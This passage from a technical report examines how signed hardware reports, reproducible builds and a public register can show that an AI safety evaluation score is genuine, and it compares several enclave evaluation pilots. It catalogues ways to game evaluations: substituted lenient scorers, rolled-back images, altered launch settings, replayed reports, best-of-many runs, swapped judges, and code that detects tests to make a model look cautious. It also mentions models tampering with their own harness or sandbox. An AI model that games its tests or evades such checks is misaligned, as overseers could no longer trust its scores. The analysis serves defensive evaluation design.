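| A model's output could take over the scorer | All scores are in doubt; run the test again on a corrected image |
| Someone stole the auditor's key | Scores stand for images that the auditor can confirm from separate records |
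| A library had a hole that the harness never exposed | Scores stand |

The answers can be scored again only if someone saved them. The loader in refusal-eval puts a hash of the complete log in the signed report, so the auditor can check that the saved answers are the original ones. The new score should have its own signed report from image D₂, and the register should link the two scores so that anyone who finds the old one also finds the correction.

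### Who may approve and withdraw

Existing systems often let the owner of a model decide which software may run it. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for example, the owner defines the approved measurements, and a separate authority keeps the reference values and releases the keys that unlock the weights. This works well for protecting the owner's weights, but in a safety evaluation it would let the developer decide which tests count. NVIDIA also says its design doesn't cover the threat of a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system.

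For refusal-eval, the auditor and the register's keeper should both have to sign an approval. Either of them should be able to suspend an image without the other, because a mistaken suspension causes a delay of a few days, while a mistaken approval can put a false score into circulation. Both should have to sign again to lift the suspension.

The developer should be able to report flaws but not to withdraw an image. Otherwise, it could withdraw a harness because it disliked the test result. A developer could still try to get an image withdrawn by reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, so the register should publish who reported each flaw and when, and the auditor should have a deadline for deciding on each report.

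In all three precedents, the company that runs the service also publishes the hashes. A harness register needs a keeper that gains nothing from the scores, such as a standards body or a government AI institute. An institute that writes its own tests would have a different conflict of interest, because withdrawing an image would mean admitting its own mistake. It would need an outside auditor with the power to suspend its images.

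## Checking one launch from hash to source

Suppose a developer publishes a refusal rate of 70% on the hypothetical harness refusal-eval, and a regulator has to decide whether to believe it. The regulator can obtain a signed hardware report, the register's entry for the image, a provenance record and the auditor's review. Even if all four are genuine, they may describe different software or different runs, so the regulator also has to check that they match.

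### The procedure

In this example the enclave is an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA graphics processor, and M covers the container's digest and start command. The hashes are invented and only four characters long:

```
nonce                  6f05
source commit C        c0f3
image digest D         d4a1
launch measurement M   7b2e
model weights          5e20
judge weights          70be
test requests          91af
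final settings         2b77
result record          a9e4
```

The regulator then does the following:

1. Before the run, send the enclave the nonce 6f05. Afterwards, reject the report unless it contains 6f05.
2. Check the report's signature against Intel's certificates, and reject any firmware older than the oldest version still considered safe. Do the same for the graphics processor's own report, using NVIDIA's certificates.
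3. Read the measurement in the report, which is 7b2e, and reject the report if the enclave was in debug mode.
4. Recompute the measurement from image d4a1, the approved start command, the guest system and the firmware. The result must also be 7b2e.
5. Find d4a1 in the register and use the inclusion proof to confirm that the entry is in the transparency log.
6. Get the register's latest status list and confirm that nobody had withdrawn d4a1 by the time of the run.
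7. Rebuild commit c0f3 and confirm that the result is d4a1, or check a provenance record that links the two.
8. Check the auditor's signature on the review, and confirm that the review names c0f3 and covers the scorer.
9. Hash the result record and confirm that the report contains that hash, a9e4. Compare the weights, requests and settings listed in the record with the expected ones.

If every step succeeds, the regulator knows that genuine hardware ran the reviewed harness and got this score for these weights on these requests.

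An altered harness also gets a valid hardware signature, so stopping after step 2 would miss the change. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) tested a similar shortcut in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*. They wrote a program that decides from signed test results whether a company may release an AI system, and tried to fool it in nine ways, such as presenting an expired result or one from another deployment. A version that checked little more than signatures stopped three of the nine attempts. The full version, which also checked who had signed each result, how old it was and which files it described, stopped eight.

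Step 2 uses two reports because the model runs on the graphics processor, which Intel's report doesn't cover. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the two reports together cover the whole setup, including the encrypted link between the processors. If the regulator checked only Intel's report, it couldn't rule out that the model was running on an ordinary graphics card whose memory the host can read and change.

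Step 4 can succeed even if nobody knows what some of the measured files do. For example, the regulator can hash the cloud provider's firmware without seeing its source code. The web guide *Reproducibility* therefore grades each layer separately, from R0 for an opaque binary to R4 for one that anyone can rebuild. According to the guide, a fully reproducible application on an opaque operating system and firmware is common on public clouds. The regulator should record these grades with the result so that readers can see which layers it traced to source.

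Only the report on the run needs a nonce. Imamura explains that a hardware report on a build or an automated audit certifies a finished computation, so people can reuse it for every later launch. Such a report remains valid until the chip maker revokes the firmware version that produced it.

The developer and the evaluator should request a report at launch and go through steps 1 to 8 with it before sending their secrets into the enclave, because the final report comes only after the secrets have been sent. In the design by Trask and colleagues, as in Kettle, the launch report includes an encryption key, so the evaluator can send test requests that only the checked enclave can read.

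### How the score is bound to the launch

The hardware records M before the test begins, so a report containing only M and a nonce could accompany any score. The harness therefore writes a result record at the end of the run and asks the hardware to sign a report that includes the record's hash. in-toto has a format for test results that could carry the record:

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
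  "subject": [
    { "name": "model weights", "digest": { "sha256": "5e20" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<in-toto test result v0.1>",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "refusal-eval", "digest": { "sha256": "d4a1" } },
      { "name": "judge weights", "digest": { "sha256": "70be" } },
      { "name": "test requests", "digest": { "sha256": "91af" } },
      { "name": "final settings", "digest": { "sha256": "2b77" } }
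    ],
    "<evaluator's address>/run": {
      "nonce": "6f05",
      "refused": 700, "evasive": 200, "complied": 100, "errors": 0,
      "logHash": "c3d8"
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the model, so readers can look up results by its weights. The format suits ordinary software tests better than safety evaluations because it has fields for the names of tests that passed, failed or gave a warning, but none for a score. The source code of autogov, a tool that handles such statements, allows only three overall results: PASSED, WARNED and FAILED. The evaluator therefore has to set a pass mark before the run, here 65%, and put the counts in a custom field. Standard tools ignore custom fields, so the regulator needs software that reads the counts.

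Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both let the running program put 64 bytes of its own data in a hardware report. Arko and Asad use the first 32 bytes for the hash of a build record and the rest for the nonce, and refusal-eval can do the same with its result record:

```
report data = H( result record ) | nonce = a9e4 | 6f05
```

The hardware then signs M together with the record's hash and the nonce. If the developer later changes 700 refusals to 900 in the record, its hash will no longer be a9e4. The regulator relies on steps 4 to 8 to show that reviewed code produced the record, as it does for the loader's other hashes.

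It's easy to leave the score out of the signed data by mistake. Schnabl and colleagues say their final report covers the result, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the audit files to the signing step. A programmer who copied the pseudocode exactly would produce a report that would be consistent with any score.

A harness could also have the hardware sign every answer separately. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model's weights once at startup and then signs records linking that hash, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. This would help someone who needs to prove where a particular answer came from. One record with the hash of the full log is enough to support a refusal rate.

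### Sending the provenance record along

*Reproducibility* also recommends hashing the build's provenance record into the hardware report, so that the two stay together. The developer of refusal-eval can't put the record in the image, because the record contains D and adding it would change D. Instead, the developer sends the record into the enclave after launch. The loader then adds the provenance record's hash to the result record, because the 64 bytes available in the hardware report are already full.

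Anyone who receives the report then knows which provenance record belongs with it, and nobody can substitute another one later. This is convenient, but it doesn't make the provenance more reliable, because an altered harness running as D′ could load the genuine record for D and include its hash. The regulator still has to check the builder's signature and confirm that the digest in the record is the one from step 4.

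The same technique proves more in Arko and Asad's system, because the enclave that signs the report also carried out the build and wrote the record. A report from an enclave running refusal-eval doesn't show how someone built its image months earlier.

### Four attempts to cheat

The procedure should stop a developer who tries any of the following:

| What the developer does | What the regulator sees | Step that fails |
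|---|---|---|
| Runs the lenient scorer and says the image is D | The report contains 19cd, but the recomputed value is 7b2e | 4 |
| Runs D after the auditor has withdrawn it over a security hole | All the hashes match, but the status is "withdrawn" | 6 |
| Runs D with a setting that limits the test to the first 100 requests | The report contains 44d0 instead of 7b2e | 4 |
| Presents a real report from an earlier run on a more cautious model | The nonce is 38aa instead of 6f05 | 1 |

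**Altered scorer.** The developer might admit to running a different image, e8b6, and supply everything needed to recompute its measurement. Step 4 would then succeed, but step 5 would fail because e8b6 isn't in the register. Even if the developer bribed the register's keeper to add it, step 7 would fail because rebuilding c0f3 gives d4a1, not e8b6. If the developer committed the lenient scorer and built the image from that new commit, step 7 would succeed, but step 8 would fail because the auditor's review doesn't cover the commit.

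**Old image.** This is the rollback attack described earlier, and only step 6 catches it.

**Changed arguments.** In the earlier example, changing a setting in the start command raised the refusal rate from 70% to 95%. On a platform that doesn't measure the start command, step 4 would succeed, and the regulator would have to notice the change in step 9, where the record shows 100 answers and an unfamiliar settings hash. An evaluator who checks the launch report first can prevent the run. kvant describes an administrator who edits a confidential container's configuration to allow remote commands. The container still starts, but its measurements no longer match, so the key service doesn't release secrets to it.

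The nonce protects against a replayed report only if the regulator picks it at random and never reuses it. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay prevention out of their published protocols and note that a real system needs it. Step 9 adds some protection because the old record contains the hash of the more cautious model's weights, but the regulator has to know which hash to expect.

### Ten runs and one published score

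If the developer runs refusal-eval ten times and publishes only the best result, all nine steps still succeed, because the hardware, image, settings and record are all genuine.

As in the earlier example of 27 runs, this raises the score by only a point or two, but that can change the result near a pass mark. Suppose the regulator requires 71%, and the model averages 70% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. One run has about a 16% chance of passing, while ten runs have about an 82% chance of including at least one pass.

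A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the developer can start ten enclaves and give each the same nonce, 6f05. If the harness takes the nonce only at the end, the developer can finish all ten runs first and then request a nonce for the best one. The harness should not start without a nonce, and the evaluator should encrypt the test requests so that only one enclave can decrypt them. If the reviewed code runs the test once and then shuts down, the evaluator must send the requests again for each further run and can therefore count the runs. This works only if the developer has no other copy of the requests.

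With public requests, the main remedy is to register runs in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for this in behavioural studies of AI, where another attempt takes seconds, costs pennies and leaves no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias toward the first number someone mentions, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher could have picked almost any conclusion. Vaccaro considers standard benchmarks less flexible because they fix the test set and the metrics. An approved image fixes more, but the developer can still choose which version of the model to test and how many times.

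For refusal-eval, the developer and the evaluator could sign a plan like this and enter it in the transparency log before the run:

```
model:           weights 5e20
harness:         image d4a1, judge 70be, settings 2b77
requests:        91af
number of runs:  1
score:           refusals divided by 1,000
pass mark:       65%
aborted runs:    reported, with the reason
earlier tests:   4 practice runs on weights 1d93
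```

The last line follows Vaccaro's proposal that researchers disclose their pilot tests. If the plan has to stay secret, they can commit to it by logging a salted hash. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions about whether evaluators used such a commitment and whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting those tests.

Aborted runs need a rule because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, as Trask and colleagues note. Refusals tend to be short, so a host might guess from an unusually long run that the score will be poor, and stop it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes an audit procedure for AI research agents in which every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if it never finishes. A harness could likewise count an unexplained abort as a failed run.

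A registered plan makes a missing official run easy to notice. But the developer can still test 50 versions of the model on its own machines with similar requests and submit only the best. No hardware report will cover those tests, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of them.

The procedure can also miss an input that nobody listed. If the result record left out the judge's weights, the developer could switch to a more lenient judge without changing any hash the regulator compares. Switching the judge this way was the one manipulation that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's full program missed. They then examined 714 public machine-learning pipelines that reuse earlier results when the listed inputs haven't changed. In 31% of them, at least one change to unlisted code or settings would have left an outdated result in use.

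For example, in January 2024 the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, changed a line in the script that measures how fairly its model values homes. The pipeline didn't list the script as an input, so it would have kept the old fairness statistics. To avoid such gaps, the auditor of refusal-eval should trace every file and network connection the harness uses and compare them with the record.

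### Who can do which check

Few people will go through all nine steps themselves. Most can rely on someone else for part of the work, but each time they do, they have to trust that person or organisation as well:

| Steps | Who can realistically do them | Whom everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1: nonce | A regulator or auditor involved before the run | Whoever chose and sent the nonce |
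| 2–4: hardware and measurement | Engineers at the regulator or auditor; a journalist with suitable software | The checking service |
| 5–6: register and status | Anyone with suitable software | The service that looks up the entry |
| 7: commit to image | Anyone, using provenance; engineers with access to the source, by rebuilding | The builder, or at least one honest rebuilder |
| 8: review | An expert auditor for the code; anyone for the signature | The auditor |
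| 9: result record | Anyone for published hashes; the evaluator for secret requests | The evaluator |

A journalist who investigates a score after publication is too late to send a nonce for the run, but can check whether the regulator logged the nonce and when the signed report entered the log.

Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people could review the code and rebuild it for everyone else. Rebuilding is easy to share because all honest rebuilders get the same hash, but code review is harder because two competent auditors can read the same scorer and disagree about whether it is fair.

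A regulator could also rely on the auditor's verification summary after checking that its signer is authorized to sign for the auditor. SLSA's *Verification summary* requires this check.

The computer that does the checking needs protection too. kvant warns that a verifier is only as secure as the place where it runs, and runs its own on separate IBM hardware designed to keep out even the operator. For government agencies that use AI to assess grant applications, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an independent organisation, such as an audit authority, check the hardware reports. The agency would sign the list of approved hashes and put it in a public log in advance. In a safety evaluation, the developer shouldn't sign that list, since it could approve its own lenient scorer.

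The risks add up when different organisations handle different steps. Suppose a regulator delegates four steps to four firms, and each firm independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest or hacked. The chance that at least one firm is compromised is about 19%, and at most steps a single compromised firm can get a false score accepted. If two firms do each step and the regulator accepts only matching answers, the chance that both firms on the same step are compromised is about 1%.

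A regulator with few engineers should probably do steps 1 and 6 itself. They take little work, and they depend on what the regulator knows at the time of the run, so nobody can fully repeat them afterwards. It can more safely delegate the rebuild, because anyone with the source and the saved inputs can repeat it later if doubts arise.

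## How AI evaluation pilots tied their hashes to source

Since 2024, researchers have run at least five AI evaluations in enclaves, some as pilots between organisations and some as prototypes. In each case, the hardware could sign a measurement of the software it had started. None of the teams seems to have published everything an outsider would need to trace that measurement to reviewed code. The missing pieces differ between projects, and most look fixable.

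### Reviewed code behind an unexplained measurement

The nonprofit OpenMined, which develops PySyft, ran the earliest of these pilots in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the participants used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's proprietary models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the Institute's confidential tests.

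A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then read and signed the code before an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it. The participants could also use attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA to confirm that the enclave's measurements matched the expected values.

The participants had reviewed the evaluation code, which was only part of what the enclave ran. The code could import any Python package, and a package can replace the scorer while the harness runs. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues don't explain where the expected measurements came from or whether anyone could rebuild the corresponding PySyft image. The pilot was meant to find out how two organisations might jointly approve a computation on data they keep from each other, and they state that it wasn't about attestation.

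### A rebuild with nothing to compare it to

Schnabl and colleagues planned to cover much more of the chain in *Attestable Audits*, which they published in June 2025. Their protocol has three stages, each in its own enclave:

1. **Preparation.** The developer sends in a model, and the enclave makes a smaller version by storing the weights less precisely. The hardware signs a report with the hashes of both versions.
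2. **Audit.** The auditor's code and data go into a new enclave with the smaller model. The hardware signs a report that is meant to link all of them to the result.
3. **Use.** Another enclave offers the model to the public. It checks the hash of the weights against the earlier reports and shuts down if they don't match. Users get a signed report that links each answer to the model and its audit result.

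The third stage guards against a developer having a cautious model tested and then selling a different one, a problem that most of the other pilots do not address. The protection is complete only if the public gets the version that the auditor tested. The prototype tested a reduced-precision version of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same model at higher precision scored 58.9% on a graphics processor, though part of the difference came from a different context size. If the developer offers the full model to the public, the reports prove that the tested version came from it, but not that the two behave alike.

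Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the enclave's base image, build scripts and hashes to connect the measurement with source code. They write that "anyone can rebuild and inspect the exact evaluation environment" and compare this with Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple's system is a poor precedent because outsiders can inspect its images but can't rebuild them.

Nobody has stated which PCR values (the measurements that Nitro enclaves report) the prototype's code should produce when rebuilt. The paper contains none, and it doesn't link to the code. A public repository, *Haven* by chrisschnabl, appears to hold the prototype. Its main README has commands for building and starting an enclave, but no expected PCR values, and the project has published no releases. The commands are also for a folder that the README describes as a first prototype without safety benchmarks, while the benchmark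 code is in other folders. Someone who follows the main instructions will therefore get a measurement, but probably not the one from the published experiments.

The researchers could easily fix this by marking the commit they used and publishing its three PCR values with the version of nitro-cli that produced them. Anyone repeating the build would still depend on the kernel that AWS supplies precompiled, which Trail of Bits couldn't reproduce from AWS's source.

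The auditor's code enters the enclave after launch, so the PCR values don't cover it. In the paper's pseudocode, a single hash covers both the auditor's code and data. Suppose the auditor of the invented harness refusal-eval publishes the scorer and keeps the 1,000 requests secret. Outsiders can't calculate the combined hash without the requests, so they can't confirm that the published scorer is the one that ran. Hashing the code and data separately would solve this.

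### The Gemini pilot

The most ambitious pilot used real secrets from both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August, and Trask and colleagues describe it in the accompanying technical report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

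The enclave was a machine on Google's cloud with an Intel TDX processor and one NVIDIA H100, running Google's Confidential Space. After launch, Google streamed in the model's weights, and Google's own model server answered the prompts. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, and its staff evaluated them. The grading therefore seems to have happened outside the enclave. If so, a hardware report could show how the model produced its answers but not how AVERI judged them. That is less worrying than a scorer written by the developer, because AVERI doesn't sell the model.

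Trask and colleagues say that every layer above the chip maker's own code should come from public source through a reproducible build. Otherwise, users can see that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which software. They also say each participant should check the hardware report without relying on a central service. The pilot fell short on both points, and they list the gaps.

Their paper also leaves out the values an outsider would start from. It gives no measurement, image digest or source commit, identifies PySyft only as version 0.10.x, and doesn't mention a hash of the weights. Even if all the code were public, an outsider couldn't tell which version of Gemini had answered the prompts.

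### A guest system that only Google can build

Google publishes the source code and reference values of Confidential Space's guest operating system, and outside reviewers have validated the process that builds it. However, every build takes as an input private signing keys that only Google has, so nobody else can produce the same image.

An outsider can therefore confirm that the enclave ran a guest that Google released, and can read the guest's purported source, but can't confirm that the guest was built from it. This matters because the guest reports the container's digest. If refusal-eval ran on Confidential Space, a guest built from altered source could start D′, the image with the lenient scorer, and report D. Google's reference value for that guest would match the measurement, so the verifier wouldn't detect the substitution.

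Someone inside Google, or an attacker in its build system, would have to create the altered guest. The outside validation of the build process makes this less likely, but a rebuild would test each monthly release directly.

Google could probably close this gap without giving up its keys, because a signature can be public even though the key that made it is secret. A rebuilder would work like this:

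1. Build every part of the guest from source, leaving out the signatures.
2. Copy the signatures from Google's released image into the places where they belong.
3. Check each signature with Google's public key.
4. Calculate the measurement of the assembled guest and compare it with the one in the hardware report.

If the source were different, the measurement wouldn't match, and the old signatures wouldn't be valid for the new files. Google would first have to remove any other differences between builds and document where each signature goes. Google could also send its keys into an enclave and run an attested build there, so outsiders would no longer have to trust its build staff.

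### Inference code that AVERI couldn't fully inspect

Trask and colleagues planned to let Google hide parts of its inference code if an automatic check showed that those parts called only approved functions from open-source libraries. But Gemini uses some proprietary functions with no equivalent in those libraries, and replacing them was too large a job for the project. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, and the automatic check couldn't cover the rest.

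Unreviewed code inside an enclave could copy AVERI's prompts to Google, or detect a test and make the model more cautious. Encrypting the enclave's memory prevents neither, because the code is already running inside the enclave.

Developers can limit leaks without showing anyone the code. In the pilot, Google's model server communicated through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. If reviewed software starts the server without network access and passes only prompts and answers through the socket, the server has few ways to send anything out. It could hide a prompt in an answer, but the answers go only to the evaluator. Trask and colleagues don't say whether the pilot restricted the server this way.

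Altered answers are harder to rule out, because even a completely isolated server still decides what the model appears to say. There are at least three possible remedies:

- Google could rewrite the proprietary functions with open-source ones, as originally planned. This might make the model slower, and it might reveal some of what Google wants to hide.
- A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the proprietary code, build the image and publish its digest.
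- The evaluator could put the same harmless questions to the enclave and to Google's commercial service and compare the answers. This might expose a substituted model, but not code that reacts only to safety tests.

A private review seems the most practical of these for a large developer. It would also have to cover updates, since Google presumably changes its inference code often.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might one day catch models that try to tamper with their own tests. In their scenario, if a model altered its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A launch measurement can't detect such tampering, because the hardware takes the measurement before the model produces any output. The enclave would also need a way to check files while it runs, such as Tinfoil's block-by-block check of weights.

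### Google's signature on a test of Google's model

In the design by Trask and colleagues, the participants check a report signed with a key rooted in the processor, but in the pilot they relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report. Google, which certified the result, had also developed the model, operated the cloud, built the guest and supplied the guest's reference values.

This weakens the usual argument for trusting an enclave. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat, which users may reasonably think unlikely. But if the provider also issues the final report, it could in principle issue a false one without the chip maker's help.

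The remedy is to give participants the original reports from the Intel and NVIDIA chips, which they could check themselves or have checked by a service with no stake in the score. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that anyone can run an attestation service, though users then have to trust whoever runs it. But an independent verifier would be of limited use without a reproducible guest, because it would still have to compare the measurement with a reference value from Google.

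### Why AVERI may have accepted the setup

Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew it couldn't inspect all the code and accepted the overall setup with the enclave. They don't give AVERI's reasons or report how Singapore's institute judged the same gaps.

One likely reason is that the usual way to test a proprietary model, through the developer's API, was worse. It gives the developer every prompt in plain text, so evaluators depend on a contract and the developer's promise not to keep logs. The prompts in this pilot came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, so an accidental leak into training data would have been especially harmful. On an ordinary API, one badly configured log could cause such a leak. In the pilot, a leak would probably have required a serious bug or code that deliberately sent the prompts out.

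The setup is therefore easier to defend as protection for the prompts than as proof of a score. Isaac and colleagues present it mainly as a way to stop models from seeing test questions in advance. A regulator who wants evidence that Google tested the model it sells would have less reason to accept it, because with the code unread and the weights unidentified, the regulator would have to take Google's word for it.

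The announcements make stronger claims than the paper does. Isaac and colleagues state that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same claim about prompts and responses. Neither announcement mentions the unread code or the fact that outsiders can't rebuild the guest. The published evidence supports only the narrower claim that Google couldn't see the prompts if its own guest, inference code and attestation service behaved as described.

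### What dstack and Tinfoil supply

Other teams have built on platforms that already provide part of the chain. Auditors tend to invent a protocol and establish trust from scratch for each new enclave audit, so *Cove* (2026) divides audits into attested steps that teams can combine and reuse. The researchers released their code and ran a confidential benchmark on Intel TDX, using Phala's cloud service, which runs dstack.

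dstack offers the link that was missing under the Gemini pilot. According to Yin, Wang and Miller, its original contributors, the operating system has deterministic builds, so anyone can verify the hash of its image. An outsider could in principle trace that layer to source without asking the cloud provider for anything.

For the containers on top, Phala explains in its documentation that the hash of the configuration file proves which images ran, but not that they came from particular source code. It recommends adding Sigstore provenance or reproducible builds. Even proving which images ran requires the file to name each one by its digest, and the introductory example by Yin and colleagues names a vLLM image by the tag "latest" instead.

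Phala also describes an optional public list of approved configurations, kept in a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain). Only configurations on the list can start, and every addition produces a public record that outsiders can monitor. The list resembles the register for refusal-eval, but the value of the list depends on who controls the contract. A developer that controls it can approve its own lenient scorer, though not secretly. Yin and colleagues mention rules that require several parties to approve an update, which would suit an evaluation better. The abstract of *Cove* doesn't indicate whether the benchmark used provenance or an approval list.

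The security firm zkSecurity audited dstack and found that the production version included qemu-guest-agent, a program through which a host machine can send commands to the guest. It also reported that the firmware build trusted the host's virtual machine software, which is software that an enclave is supposed to guard against. Reproducible builds don't prevent such flaws, since anyone who rebuilt that version would have got a matching hash and the same weaknesses. zkSecurity recommended further audits of several parts it hadn't reviewed.

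Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used Tinfoil's platform to test whether an evaluator could study a model's internal workings without getting the weights. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out the values a model computes between its layers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the work in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post on Tinfoil's blog.

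McCann-Sayles and Verma write that this approach gives both sides cryptographic proof of exactly what ran, but their post contains no measurement, image digest or commit that an outsider could use to check this. A full trace looks feasible because vllm-lens and vLLM are open source. Tinfoil's packaging tool can also recreate the hash of any model with public weights, though they don't mention whether Pour Demain used it.

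Proprietary models would need more new code for this kind of test. The values inside a model can reveal a lot about its weights, so a developer will want to control what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without the weights. It concludes that the enclave technology is ready for production, but that developers still have to build and test the interface. An auditor would have to review that interface especially carefully, since both sides' secrets pass through it.

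### Review as the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review, not computing, now delay double-blind evaluations. The participants' accounts fit this conclusion, but few published measurements support it.

The only timings come from the 2024 pilot. Creating and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, or about 4%. The test used a tiny model and only five questions, and the total didn't include legal work. The team planned to record how long each organisation's internal approvals took, but published no figure. The Gemini paper contains no timings for review or legal work.

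Computing speed and cost depend heavily on the hardware and the kind of test. Both OpenMined pilots cite a slowdown of less than 5% for NVIDIA's H100 enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues had no graphics processor in their enclave, and their model ran about 100 times slower than on an ordinary graphics processor. Their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on an ordinary processor without an enclave.

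In Pour Demain's tests, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7% in normal use and by 33% with vllm-lens, which copies out the model's internal values. vLLM normally records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and has the graphics processor replay them with a single instruction. The copying code can't run during a replay, so the main processor has to issue every operation separately over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better design could avoid some of this slowdown.

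Trask and colleagues are probably right about tests that use only prompts and answers on a modern graphics processor. If so, reproducible builds would save more time than faster hardware. If four evaluators wanted to use the same image and a full review took 60 hours, separate reviews would take 240 hours in total. Accepting one signed review, with each evaluator spending two hours rebuilding the image, would take 68. They could also reuse the review if the image hadn't changed. Evaluators wouldn't get these savings from a developer whose inference code is closed and changes every month.

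Trask and colleagues hope that evaluations will eventually have something like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website. Participants in the 2024 pilot asked for the same thing because they found the technical detail overwhelming. An icon would help, but it would hide who chose the reference values.

### The pilots compared

In the table, "not stated" means the published accounts cited above don't document the step, though a team may still have done it privately. The row for *Cove* draws on its abstract and the dstack documentation.

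| Pilot | Image published | Rebuildable | Provenance signed | Source reviewed | Approval logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluation code, by both organisations | Yes, in a log for participants |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Planned; code public, but no release | Unknown, because no expected values are public | Not stated | Not stated | Public log planned for results |
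| Gemini, 2026 | Reference values for the guest; container not stated | Guest: no; container: not stated | Not stated | Partly; some inference code unread | Not stated |
| *Cove*, 2026 | Code public; image not stated | Operating system: yes, according to dstack; containers: not stated | Optional on dstack; use not stated | dstack partly; *Cove*'s own code not stated | Optional on dstack; use not stated |
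| Pour Demain on Tinfoil, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
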